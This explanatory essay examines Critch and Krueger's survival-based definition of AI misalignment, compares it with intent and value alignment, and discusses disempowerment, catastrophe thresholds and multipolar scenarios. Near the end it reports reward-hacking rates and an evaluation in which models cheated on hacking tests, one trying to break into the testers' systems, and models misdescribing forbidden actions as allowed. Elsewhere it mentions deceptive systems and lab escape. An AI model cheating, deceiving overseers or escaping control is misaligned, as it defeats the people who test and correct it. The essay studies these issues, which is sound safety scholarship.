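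Suppose an unstoppable system kills 99 per cent of humanity. About 83 million people would be left, and they might rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99 per cent war. But he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent all future generations from existing.

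If Parfit is right, the survival definition sets a sensible threshold. But someone who cares mainly about the people alive now should think the 99 per cent war is 99 per cent as bad as extinction. Bostrom's wider category also leaves out a massacre from which humanity fully recovers, because it doesn't destroy humanity's long-term potential.

*Calamity Theory*, a book criticising the idea of existential risk, gives another reason to rank partial annihilation near extinction. Its chapter *Endgame Philosophy* treats even incomplete genocide as a threat to the whole species, because the killers want to remove some ways of being human permanently. If an AI system wiped out one people and spared the rest, no later population growth could repair the harm.

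A lasting tyranny might kill far fewer people, but it is comparable to extinction because it never ends. Human tyrannies have so far depended on people who grow old, quarrel and die. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, the Soviet government announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. An unstoppable system that enforced a dictator's rules would not die, and its police would not change sides. Some people would prefer extinction to endless generations living like that, while others would say that any life with some love and friendship is better than none. The survival definition does not distinguish this system from an unstoppable one that looks after everyone's health, since neither threatens human survival.

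Vast suffering is the harm most plausibly worse than extinction, since a dead world contains no pain. Suppose ten billion people live good lives, each worth +1, while a trillion sentient machines work in misery, each life worth −1. The total is −990 billion, compared with 0 for an empty planet. Nobody knows whether machines can suffer, and many people don't think welfare adds up like this. The people in this example could be perfectly content, as most people are today while farms kill tens of billions of animals a year. The survival definition would not count the machines' misery as misalignment, because it doesn't threaten human survival.

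Stagnation can look almost as bad as extinction if one counts all the people who might ever live. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 more human lives. He estimated that the part of the universe humanity could reach would support at least 10^34 years of human life, or about 10^32 lives of a century each. By that count, a civilisation that never left Earth would have only one in 10^16 of the lives it could have had. Most people would find it strange to call a happy civilisation lasting a billion years a near-total loss. Leaving out stagnation is therefore easier to defend than the definition's other omissions, at least when life on Earth remains good.

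### Why Critch and Krueger left them out

Critch and Krueger discussed stagnation and flawed realisation under the heading "Suboptimal futures" and gave two reasons for excluding them. They wanted to avoid a debate about what counts as a suboptimal future. They also thought that such futures "do not naively belong" under the word "existential", so few readers would be confused by their absence. They wrote that leaving other harms out was not a judgement about how much those harms matter.

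These are good reasons to limit the scope of a report on existential safety, but the argument from the word "existential" doesn't apply to the word "misaligned". A reader who isn't surprised when a report on existential risk leaves out tyranny would still be very surprised to learn that a machine that enslaved everyone was not misaligned.

ARCHES discusses some ways people could lose power, but it counts them as dangers because they could lead to extinction. In one scenario, autonomous companies gradually take over most trade and consumption, and people lose the economic power to secure their own survival. Critch and Krueger call an economy run mostly by and for machines a bleak future to many, "but not yet a global threat to human survival". It becomes such a threat if the machines can expand their economy without people and its waste or demand for resources makes the Earth uninhabitable.

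In another scenario, people grow physically and mentally weaker because machines do everything for them. Critch and Krueger say this would seriously threaten the value of human society, and they suggest tracking attention span, literacy, numeracy and social skills to detect any decline. But they list the scenario because weaker people might mismanage dangerous technology. If people became helpless and the machines looked after them safely forever, the machines would not count as misaligned under the survival definition.

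Critch and Krueger hope that many methods for preventing extinction would also help against other catastrophes, and this hope is sometimes justified. One research direction in ARCHES is finding ways for people to shut down a system safely or take over its work. A reliable shutdown method would help as much against a system that was rigging elections as against one that was poisoning the air, unless the person using the system to rig elections also controlled the shutdown. Tools for detecting when a system is deceiving its operators would also be widely useful, since a system could use deception to prepare almost any kind of harm.

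But suppose engineers build an AI whose only purpose is to keep humanity alive. People start wars and can make pathogens, so the AI confines them to separate settlements, closes their laboratories and listens to their conversations. Unlike the paperclip maker, which kept people in a warehouse to save space, this AI restricts people to protect them. Each restriction makes extinction less likely, so preventing extinction here conflicts with preventing tyranny.

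The conflict already exists in arguments about human governments. Bostrom has suggested that a future invention might let small groups easily devastate civilisation, and that preventing this could require much stronger states and worldwide surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical forum post, calls this hypothesis "a wet blanket thrown over Enlightenment values", by which it means political liberty and technological progress.

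Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that without surveillance there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, while with surveillance the chances are 1 per cent and 10 per cent. If extinction has a cost of 1 and tyranny a cost of *w*, surveillance reduces the expected cost when

0.01 + 0.10*w* < 0.05 + 0.02*w*,

which means when *w* is less than 0.5. Someone who thinks tyranny is less than half as bad as extinction should accept the surveillance, and someone who thinks it is worse than that should refuse. Critch hoped that people could work together without comparing tyranny with extinction. They can do so while they are designing off switches, but not when they have to decide whether to build the guardian.

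### Is losing control a catastrophe in itself?

Many writers on AI risk treat the loss of human control as a catastrophe. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung says the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity has "immense moral and prudential significance". *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), includes threats to human autonomy or potential as well as threats to existence.

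It isn't always clear whether these writers fear the loss of control itself or what might follow it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that a race between the United States and China risks being overtaken by a rival, starting a war, and losing control of humanity's future. They say losing control could also endanger human survival, so someone who cared only about extinction could agree with them.

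The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), explains the connection. People now make many important decisions, and most of them care whether humanity continues. If indifferent machines made those decisions instead, humanity would lose a safeguard. But Bales also separates disempowerment from extinction and distinguishes three forms of it:

- **Domination.** AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can get people to do things they wouldn't otherwise do.
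- **Incapacitation.** People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance to get food and shelter, form friendships or do something meaningful.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

People could suffer one of these harms without the others. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy, but they might hardly notice in daily life. In another example from Bales, a rich AI system pays people wages to work for it. That gives it power over them, but it needn't stop them from living well and might even help.

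How much people would lose depends partly on the machines' goals. A trading system whose goal is to give good advice on one share in the next minute has little reason to control civilisation. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to extract more and more work from people and to suppress even small interference. Bales also points out that machines would control people only if people were still useful or threatening to them. Much more capable machines might have no reason to give anyone orders, but they could still incapacitate people by taking resources that people need.

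Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from a democracy's. Even the galaxy case is unclear, because if the machines had moral status and vastly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have most of the influence. Bales adds that this would not make it a good idea to create them.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is dominated if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still dominated. Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master* applies this argument to AI. If Pettit and Sparrow are right, a benevolent system that could do as it liked with humanity would wrong people even if it never did anything they disliked.

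The objection that unstoppable systems wrong people by ending their autonomy applies only to systems that could also control what people do. If it applied to every unstoppable system, the survival definition would be wrong about all survivable prepotent systems, including the one that builds hospitals. But people can be unable to stop something without being ruled by it, as with the tides. Machines that spread irreversibly across the deserts and ignored people would be prepotent if they changed the Earth enough, but they wouldn't be able to give people orders.

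Even then, such power might be legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they play, with their consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say the coach disempowers the team. But unlike players on a team, people couldn't leave a system that ran the Earth, and their grandchildren would never have agreed to it.

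The philosopher Morgan Luck replied to Sparrow that being dominated by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". Many religious people believe that they live under an all-powerful God and don't think this ruins their lives. Someone can agree that a benevolent machine would make people less free and still think that ending disease and war would be worth that loss. Others would refuse the exchange, and both positions are reasonable.

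The harm also depends on how far people could still steer a system they couldn't stop. Germany's constitution bars amendments to some principles, such as human dignity, and few Germans consider themselves disempowered by it, but they can adopt a new constitution. A system that people could direct in everything except its own existence would be somewhat like a constitution they could never replace. That would be a loss of freedom, but far less serious than everyone dying.

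If one accepted the objection in full, every prepotent system would be misaligned, and the survival test would no longer distinguish between them. Critch and Krueger might not mind the practical result. They wrote that developing any of the capabilities that could make a system prepotent would mean facing "a considerable and highly objectionable risk", because humanity could lose control of the future. They object to unstoppable systems without calling them all misaligned.

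### The case against defining safety by catastrophe

Philosophers have also criticised defining the whole field of AI safety by catastrophe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare two conceptions of the field. On the "Catastrophic Conception", it is mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. On the "Safety Conception", it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that the Safety Conception better explains what existing research has in common and would do more to reduce harm.

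They argue in part that large and small harms often have the same causes. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Most technical safety research also uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Limiting the field to work on future catastrophes would exclude much of this research or force researchers to explain how it might help prevent one.

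Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that if "safety" means preventing catastrophe, governments may not consult experts on bias, privacy or misinformation, and companies can talk about safety while resisting rules that would reduce present harms. They anticipate the objection that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it reduced harm the most, but not automatically. They suspect that other work would often reduce harm more.

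Not all of this applies to the survival definition. Critch and Krueger define a category of system, not a field of research, and a narrow category can be useful within a broad field, just as a strict definition of death doesn't stop doctors from treating broken arms. ARCHES also describes fairness, accountability and transparency as present problems that could later affect human survival. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that getting angry with people for worrying about unfair loans instead of extinction would only slow computer science down, because everyone who studied harmful outcomes was working against the same habit of mentioning only benefits.

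The survival definition can separate failures that have the same cause. Suppose two unstoppable systems both learn to please their overseers instead of telling them the truth. One hides a leak that eventually makes the air unbreathable, and the other hides a famine that kills two billion people. An engineer who wants to know what went wrong should study the two failures together, but only the first system is misaligned under the survival definition.

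Under the survival definition, a developer could also correctly say that its unstoppable machine was not misaligned, and most listeners would take this as a much stronger promise than the developer had made.

Like the survival definition, a definition based on harm could miss domination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. A benevolent machine that ruled without anyone's consent might harm nobody in the ordinary sense, but Pettit and Sparrow would still object to it.

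### Societal-scale risk and the law

Critch's companion term, "societal-scale risk", covers these other catastrophes without ranking them against extinction, and others have adopted it. In a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, many leading AI scientists called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

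In the same year, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy that sorts such risks by who is responsible and what they intended. It has six types:

- harm from many actors when nobody in particular is responsible;
- an AI system with a much bigger effect than its makers expected;
- an AI system with a worse effect than its makers expected;
- companies that know about a harm and carry on regardless;
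- criminals who use AI as a weapon;
- states that use AI as a weapon.

This way of sorting doesn't require a threshold between extinction and other harms. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the earlier taxonomy doesn't explicitly consider *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all people. Not needing a threshold makes the earlier taxonomy useful for asking how something might go wrong and whom to hold accountable. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from many published lists, includes that taxonomy among its sources. But "societal-scale" has no sharp boundary, so it can't serve the purpose for which Critch and Krueger chose survival.

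Lawmakers do need a threshold, and California set one far below extinction. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a developer's most advanced models could materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

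The number 50 is as arbitrary as any cut-off, but a legislature can vote on it and a court can count deaths. The low threshold also suits the law's purpose of making companies take precautions while people can still correct their mistakes. A system that killed two billion people in one such incident would far exceed California's threshold, but it would not count as misaligned under the survival definition. A system that quietly and permanently took over every important human decision, without injuring anyone or damaging any property, would meet neither threshold.

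## How does the survival definition differ from other definitions of misalignment?

Under the survival definition, whether a system is misaligned depends only on whether humanity can survive it. Most other definitions are based on what the system is trying to do, how it behaves or whose values it serves. If a system took over every important human decision against people's wishes but hurt nobody, most alignment researchers would call it misaligned, but it would not be misaligned under the survival definition.

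### Aims, behaviour and values

Paul Christiano's 2018 definition is based on an AI system's aims. He told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a system is intent aligned if it tries to do what people want, and misaligned if it doesn't. In his stereotypical bad case, the system wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips in the long run, while people want humanity to flourish.

An intent-aligned system can still be wrong about what people want. Suppose a household robot buys apples because it thinks its owner likes them, but she prefers oranges. The robot is intent aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that such a system must act on something like a hypothesis about the person's wishes. A robot that bought oranges only because it loved them would bring home the right fruit without being intent aligned.

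Under Carlsmith's own definition, behaviour is misaligned if the system's designers didn't intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a system trying to make money on the stock market loses it by misjudging a share price, the loss is unintended but isn't misaligned behaviour, because it comes from a lack of competence. Misaligned behaviour is usually competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

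Carlsmith calls a system *fully aligned* if it would not misbehave in this way whatever physically possible information it received, and *practically aligned* if it does not do so with the information it will actually receive.

Much misaligned behaviour does not threaten humanity. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system is supposed to supply electricity to two towns, but a problem with its objectives makes it cut one off during certain storms. Carlsmith therefore defines a narrower category, misaligned *power-seeking*, which covers active efforts, caused by problems with a system's objectives, to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend. The electricity system would fall into this category if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when people tried to take back the grid. Carlsmith considers in separate steps of the argument whether such behaviour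 would disempower humanity and whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

*AI Alignment*, a survey whose later version appeared in ACM Computing Surveys in 2026, uses "misalignment" for undesirable or harmful behaviour that doesn't comply with human intentions. The harm can be trivial, as when a robot fails to clean a room the way its owner wanted. The survey treats misuse and negligence as separate sources of risk.

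In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel asks what an AI system should be aligned with. He compares six answers: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. He finds problems with each of the first five. Instructions can be followed too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. People can intend harm, and some would still want it after thinking clearly and knowing all the facts. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to do it. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that let people direct a system within limits.

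Gabriel also distinguishes *minimalist* value alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from *maximalist* value alignment, which ties it to the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the whole world. The survival definition is closer to the minimalist version because, like Yudkowsky's minimal bar, it sets a minimum requirement. But it requires much less than minimalist alignment does, since any plausible scheme of human values includes more than staying alive.

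### Five cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on particular cases:

1. **Cheating.** A coding agent overwrites the timer in a speed test, although it knows that its user wants faster code.
2. **Comfortable takeover.** An unstoppable system seizes power against its makers' wishes and then keeps everyone comfortable.
3. **Obedient destroyer.** The owner of an unstoppable system, who also designed it, orders it to destroy humanity, and it does.
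4. **Fatal error.** An unstoppable system tries to clean the air, as everybody wanted, but makes a mistake in its chemistry and leaves the Earth unsurvivable.
5. **Alien goals.** The makers of an unstoppable system put it in charge of the Earth and ask it to keep people healthy. It cares only about collecting recordings of human speech, but it does as they ask because healthy people talk more.

The table shows whether the system in each case is misaligned under each definition.

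| Definition | What it judges | Cheating | Comfortable takeover | Obedient destroyer | Fatal error | Alien goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival definition | Effects | Not covered | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intent alignment | Aims | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Misaligned behaviour | Behaviour and the aims behind it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not so far |
| Misaligned power-seeking | Behaviour and the aims behind it | No | Yes | No | No | Not so far |
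| Survey definition | Behaviour | Yes | Yes | No, it is misuse | Unclear | Not so far |
| Minimalist value alignment | Basic values and safety | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Maximalist value alignment | The best values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the moral theory | Depends on the moral theory |

The cheating agent fails the test of intent alignment only because it knows what its user wants. If it had believed that changing the timer was allowed, it would have been trying to help.

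The obedient destroyer follows one person's intentions and violates those of almost everyone else. The survey's definition refers to "human intentions" without specifying whose, so one could argue that the system is misaligned or that it is not. Because the survey separates misuse from misalignment, "not misaligned" seems the better reading. The fatal error is harder to classify. Nobody intended the result, but the survey also describes alignment as more about a system's objectives than its capabilities, and there was nothing wrong with this system's objectives.

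The collector of speech recordings has so far behaved as its makers intended, so it is practically aligned in Carlsmith's sense. But it is not fully aligned, because it is physically possible to build a machine that imitates human conversation perfectly, and the collector might then have no further use for people. Intent alignment is the only definition under which the collector's present motives make it misaligned, whatever happens next.

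The verdicts on value alignment are the least certain, because Gabriel was discussing what designers should aim for, not how to classify machines. He lists autonomy among the widely accepted parts of human well-being, so even a minimalist would probably object to the comfortable takeover. On his account, a system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do. Moral theories disagree about whether someone has done what they morally ought to do if they cause a disaster through an honest mistake, or if they do the right thing for a strange reason.

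### Is intent alignment enough for survival?

The survival definition and intent alignment give opposite results in all four cases that the survival definition covers. The obedient destroyer and the system that makes the fatal error are both intent aligned, but nobody survives them, so intent alignment is not sufficient for survivability. It isn't necessary either, because people survive the comfortable takeover and the collector of recordings, although neither system is trying to do what they want.

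Full alignment in Carlsmith's sense doesn't guarantee survival either. Carlsmith imagines that Bob, who wants only to maximise paperclips, builds Fred, who wants the same thing. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips, even when this kills Bob.

A defender of intent alignment could object that the obedient destroyer serves the wrong person, and that a system trying to do what humanity as a whole wanted would have refused the order. This objection addresses the destroyer but not the fatal error, since everybody wanted clean air. To rule out the error, the system would also have to be competent enough never to make a fatal mistake. A system that met both conditions would be survivable, provided that humanity wants to survive.

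Both additions have drawbacks, however. Appealing to what humanity wants brings back the problem of combining billions of conflicting wishes, which Critch and Krueger hoped to avoid by focusing on survival. Requiring competence extends a definition about motives to knowledge and skill, which Christiano deliberately left out so that researchers could study motives separately.

The five cases show that a system can have intent alignment or survivability without the other, but not how often this would happen. In practice, intent alignment would probably make survival much more likely. A system that is trying to help has a reason to warn people about dangers it notices and to let them correct it. By contrast, people under the collector of recordings survive only as long as nobody invents a good enough substitute for them.

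### Five routes to an unsurvivable deployment

Critch and Krueger put their questions about an unsurvivable system's developers in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines the route by which the system came into use:

1. Was no single team mainly responsible for developing the system? This is *uncoordinated development*.
2. Did the team fail to recognise that the system was prepotent or would become so? This is *unrecognised prepotence*.
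3. Did the team fail to recognise that the system was unsurvivable or would become so? This is *unrecognised misalignment*.
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's permission? This is *involuntary deployment*.
5. If every answer so far is "no", the team allowed the deployment, which makes it *voluntary*.

Every unsurvivable deployment falls under one of these headings. When several groups contribute without coordinating, the developers may not share a single set of wishes for the system to match.

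Unrecognised prepotence can happen because developers never check for it, check badly, or lose track of what a system can do after they release it. The system's behaviour might also hide its abilities. For example, if developers keep discarding versions that show dangerous abilities, they may end up keeping one whose abilities don't show. Critch and Krueger add that developers who underestimate a system's power will base their safety work on false assumptions, so they will probably overlook other dangers too.

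In unrecognised misalignment, the developers know or suspect that nobody will be able to stop their system, and they hope to use it to change the world permanently for the better. But they overestimate how safe it is, perhaps because the system deceives them.

Involuntary deployment includes accidents, which Critch and Krueger compare to a nuclear power plant meltdown. It also includes theft by hackers or an armed group, and cases in which a running system adopts the goal of being released and achieves it. A system already in use can also become unsurvivable against its developers' wishes, for instance because they failed to control its interactions with the outside world.

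Critch and Krueger suggest three reasons why developers might voluntarily deploy a system that would kill them along with everyone else. They might be indifferent to humanity and want something else that causes extinction as a side effect. They might be malicious, like a terrorist group that wrongly thinks it can control the system and use it to threaten its enemies. Or they might be confused by a bad moral argument, which an AI system could have supplied.

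Only voluntary deployment can happen without any mismatch between what the developers want and what they get. The indifferent developers are the clearest example, because they achieve their goal and don't mind the side effect. The terrorists are a more doubtful example, because they wanted to threaten their enemies, not to have everybody killed, themselves included. There would be no mismatch for a group that wanted everyone dead. The confused developers get what they want at the time, though perhaps not what they would want if they saw through the argument. In Gabriel's terms, the system satisfies their intentions but may not satisfy their informed preferences.

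Unrecognised prepotence, unrecognised misalignment and involuntary deployment all involve something the developers didn't want, but the system's aims may not be at fault. A team that underestimated its system's power could cause the fatal error with the air. Hackers could steal a perfectly obedient system and order it to destroy humanity, and the system would then be intent aligned with the hackers.

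So making every AI system try to do what its user wants would not completely close any of these routes. Besides alignment research, Critch and Krueger therefore call for a scientific theory of how to recognise prepotence, ways to stop people from misusing well-meaning developers' inventions, and measures that keep misguided people from developing such systems.

### The danger of an obedient machine

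The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power artificial superintelligence would give, whether to people or to machines. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligent system to design a deadly virus and help release it. If the system obeys, the result could be as bad as if it had turned against humanity on its own.

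The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s the cult had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Nielsen cites a historian who says the police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could give the next such group the competence earlier ones lacked.

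Developers can train a system to refuse such requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to fail as more groups build powerful systems. Armies will want systems without the restrictions of a consumer product, and so will some people who believe strongly in open access to knowledge. Others will remove the safeguards. According to Nielsen, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic viruses.

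Nielsen calls alignment a subsidiary goal. A swimmer with weak arms who hopes to reach the Olympics should strengthen them, but will end up a worse swimmer by thinking only about arm strength. Likewise, Nielsen thinks people confuse controlling a superintelligent system with being safe from it.

Nielsen also thinks alignment work may have increased the danger. Training with human feedback, which Christiano helped develop, made ChatGPT much politer and so contributed to its enormous commercial success. That success drew money and talent into the race to build more powerful systems. This part of the argument is hard to assess, because nobody knows how fast companies would have moved without such methods, or how much harm less controllable products would have done.

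Nielsen thinks the best reply to the cult example is that societies have other defences. They can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and investigate dangerous groups, and they will have AI to help them. Nielsen agrees that this approach has usually worked and will keep working for a while, but doubts that institutions can adapt quickly enough once AI speeds up science. Ordinary institutions have a much better chance if there is no cheap and easy way to end humanity left to discover.

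Nielsen's argument favours definitions based on effects, because a cult's obedient system could be as deadly as a rebellious one. But the survival definition might not cover the cult's system either. Suppose the system only designs a virus, and the cult makes it. People could switch the system off at any time, but that would not stop a virus that was already spreading. Critch and Krueger call such inventions "hazardous deliverables" and exclude the risks they pose from the scope of their research directions. If people could still have stopped the cult after the system's release, extinction became unavoidable only later, with the virus. The system would then be neither unsurvivable nor, in Christiano's sense, misaligned, even though humanity might have survived without it.

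This case would be easier for an advocate of value alignment, since almost any plausible scheme of human values forbids helping a cult kill everyone. But that doesn't resolve Nielsen's practical worry that the cult will find a system a less careful group has built.

### Judging a model on its own

Under the survival definition, whether a system is misaligned depends partly on how well people could cope with it, so an engineer can't tell by inspecting the model alone. One copy of a program could count as misaligned while an identical copy in a different world does not. Full alignment in Carlsmith's sense depends only on how the system would respond to possible inputs, so it would be the same for both copies.

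Carlsmith briefly considers dropping talk of alignment and focusing on "catastrophic behavior, whatever its source". But he says that "catastrophic" seems both too broad and too narrow for his purpose. It is too broad because not every catastrophe can keep growing as a struggle for power can, and too narrow because a system might seek power without causing a catastrophe, for instance while its developers are still testing it or when other systems are strong enough to hold it back.

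The second of these remarks also applies to the survival definition. If engineers catch a system trying to copy itself out of a laboratory before it harms anyone, humanity will survive the incident, but the engineers still need a word for what the system did. Ideally, they would have one before releasing a more capable version.

The survival definition doesn't distinguish between an AI model that cheats often and one that rarely does if neither is prepotent. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of *reward hacking*, or pursuing a high score instead of the real goal of a task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rates across 25 test scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither model is prepotent, but anyone choosing one for unsupervised work would want to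 know about this difference, so people already need a word for misbehaviour that the survival definition leaves out.

Gray Swan also thinks the small failures are evidence about larger ones. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company explains that a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work. It expects a model with this habit to cause more serious trouble when the stakes are higher. The cheating rates alone don't prove this, and researchers need a name for the habit and a way to count it before they can investigate.

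Behaviour is easier to count than motives. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model takes to reach a goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden code without breaking the rules of the exercise. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. In one case a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

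When the testers asked the models about such actions afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time. They often described forbidden actions as allowed, and the institute thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules. Christiano's definition counts a model as misaligned if it knowingly broke the rules, but not if it misunderstood them while trying to do what the testers wanted. An engineer using that definition would have to find out whether each model had understood the rules, and the models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. The institute could count both cases as cheating without finding this out.

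Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk, but that solutions to those systems' safety problems could help with more powerful systems later. They also warned that methods that worked on present systems but failed on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security.

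## Can AI systems that each serve their users be unsurvivable together?

People will probably share the world with many powerful AI systems, made by different companies and working for different owners. Even if each system passes every test its makers give it, humanity might not survive all of them together.

The survival definition covers this case without any change, since Critch and Krueger allow a collection of machines to count as one AI system. Definitions based on what people want are harder to apply to groups because, for example, ten thousand trading programs with rival owners have no common owner to satisfy. We can ask whether people can survive such a group without deciding whose wishes it should serve.

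### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger describe people as *delegating* tasks to AI systems. In the simplest case, one person, or one institution acting like one person, delegates to one system. Most technical research on catastrophic risk had concentrated on this case, but Critch and Krueger doubted that it would last once a system became powerful. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the makers might disagree about what to do with the system, especially if they had never expected to succeed. The makers would also have a financial reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories would have a reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis* is that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives to involve more stakeholders, more systems or both.

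Critch and Krueger do not claim to know whether people would cope. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, but competing traders' algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. They also imagine that half of humanity suddenly learns to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but if the most polluting industries sped up most, they could wreck the environment very quickly. Giving everyone powerful, obedient AI systems might be similarly destabilising.

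They compare the danger to carbon emissions, which countries keep producing for local economic reasons despite the combined effect. Similarly, developers could each release an algorithm that is harmless on its own, but together the algorithms could add up to "AI pollution" that eventually makes the world unsurvivable.

This problem remains even if every AI system obeys its owner. Suppose 800 companies each own an AI-run factory that releases a gas, and people can survive the gas from at most 500 factories. Every AI system does what its owner wants and tells the owner the truth about the gas. An owner who closes their factory loses the income, and everyone dies anyway because the other 799 are still running. All the owners would be better off with an agreement to close 300 factories, but somebody has to negotiate it, choose the 300 and enforce the decision.

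### The production web

The machine economy in ARCHES could begin with idealists who set up autonomous corporations to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. Others follow in mining, oil and forestry, until the machines can supply one another with everything they need.

Critch's March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives a more detailed version, about a "production web" of automated companies. The right-hand column below shows one reading of whose wishes the machines serve at each stage.

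| Stage | What happens | Does each firm's AI do what its owners want? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firms buy software that studies their cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it run their staff. | Yes |
| 2 | Firms that automate slowly fall behind, so nearly all of them automate. | Yes, though owners might prefer everyone to slow down |
| 3 | Automated firms in construction, materials and utilities trade with robotic manufacturers until they need nothing from outside. Workers leave with generous retirement packages. | Yes |
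| 4 | Goods become very cheap. The firms switch from banks to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow the money. | Yes, as far as the owners can tell |
| 5 | Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court. | Disputed |
| 6 | People realise that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, but they depend on the firms and can't stop them. | No |
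| 7 | Farmland, drinking water or oxygen runs out. | No |

Critch varies the details, but people die out in every version. In some versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of losing their customers. In the fastest, software organisations win people over with free houses and then start covering the Earth with factories, all within about two years. Each factory takes about six hours to build and produces five more a day, so one factory could lead to almost ten million in ten days.

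Critch calls such a sequence a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained as tkgilbert that market structure explains such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce more. Stopping one firm may achieve nothing, because a competitor will take its business.

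Under the survival definition, the web becomes misaligned rather late. At stage 3 it isn't even prepotent, because everyone could still agree to stop using the software, however unlikely that was. In one version, governments can't shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. But if everyone agreed to shut it down, no one would fight to keep it running, and only the machines' own defences could prevent the shutdown. Humanity therefore counts as able to save itself under this definition, even when rivalry between people makes that practically impossible.

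### Would loyal systems prevent it?

Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough to stop such a process, and might be harder than changing the structure of society. In the comments, Critch gave at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out against its will. Critch put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3 per cent.

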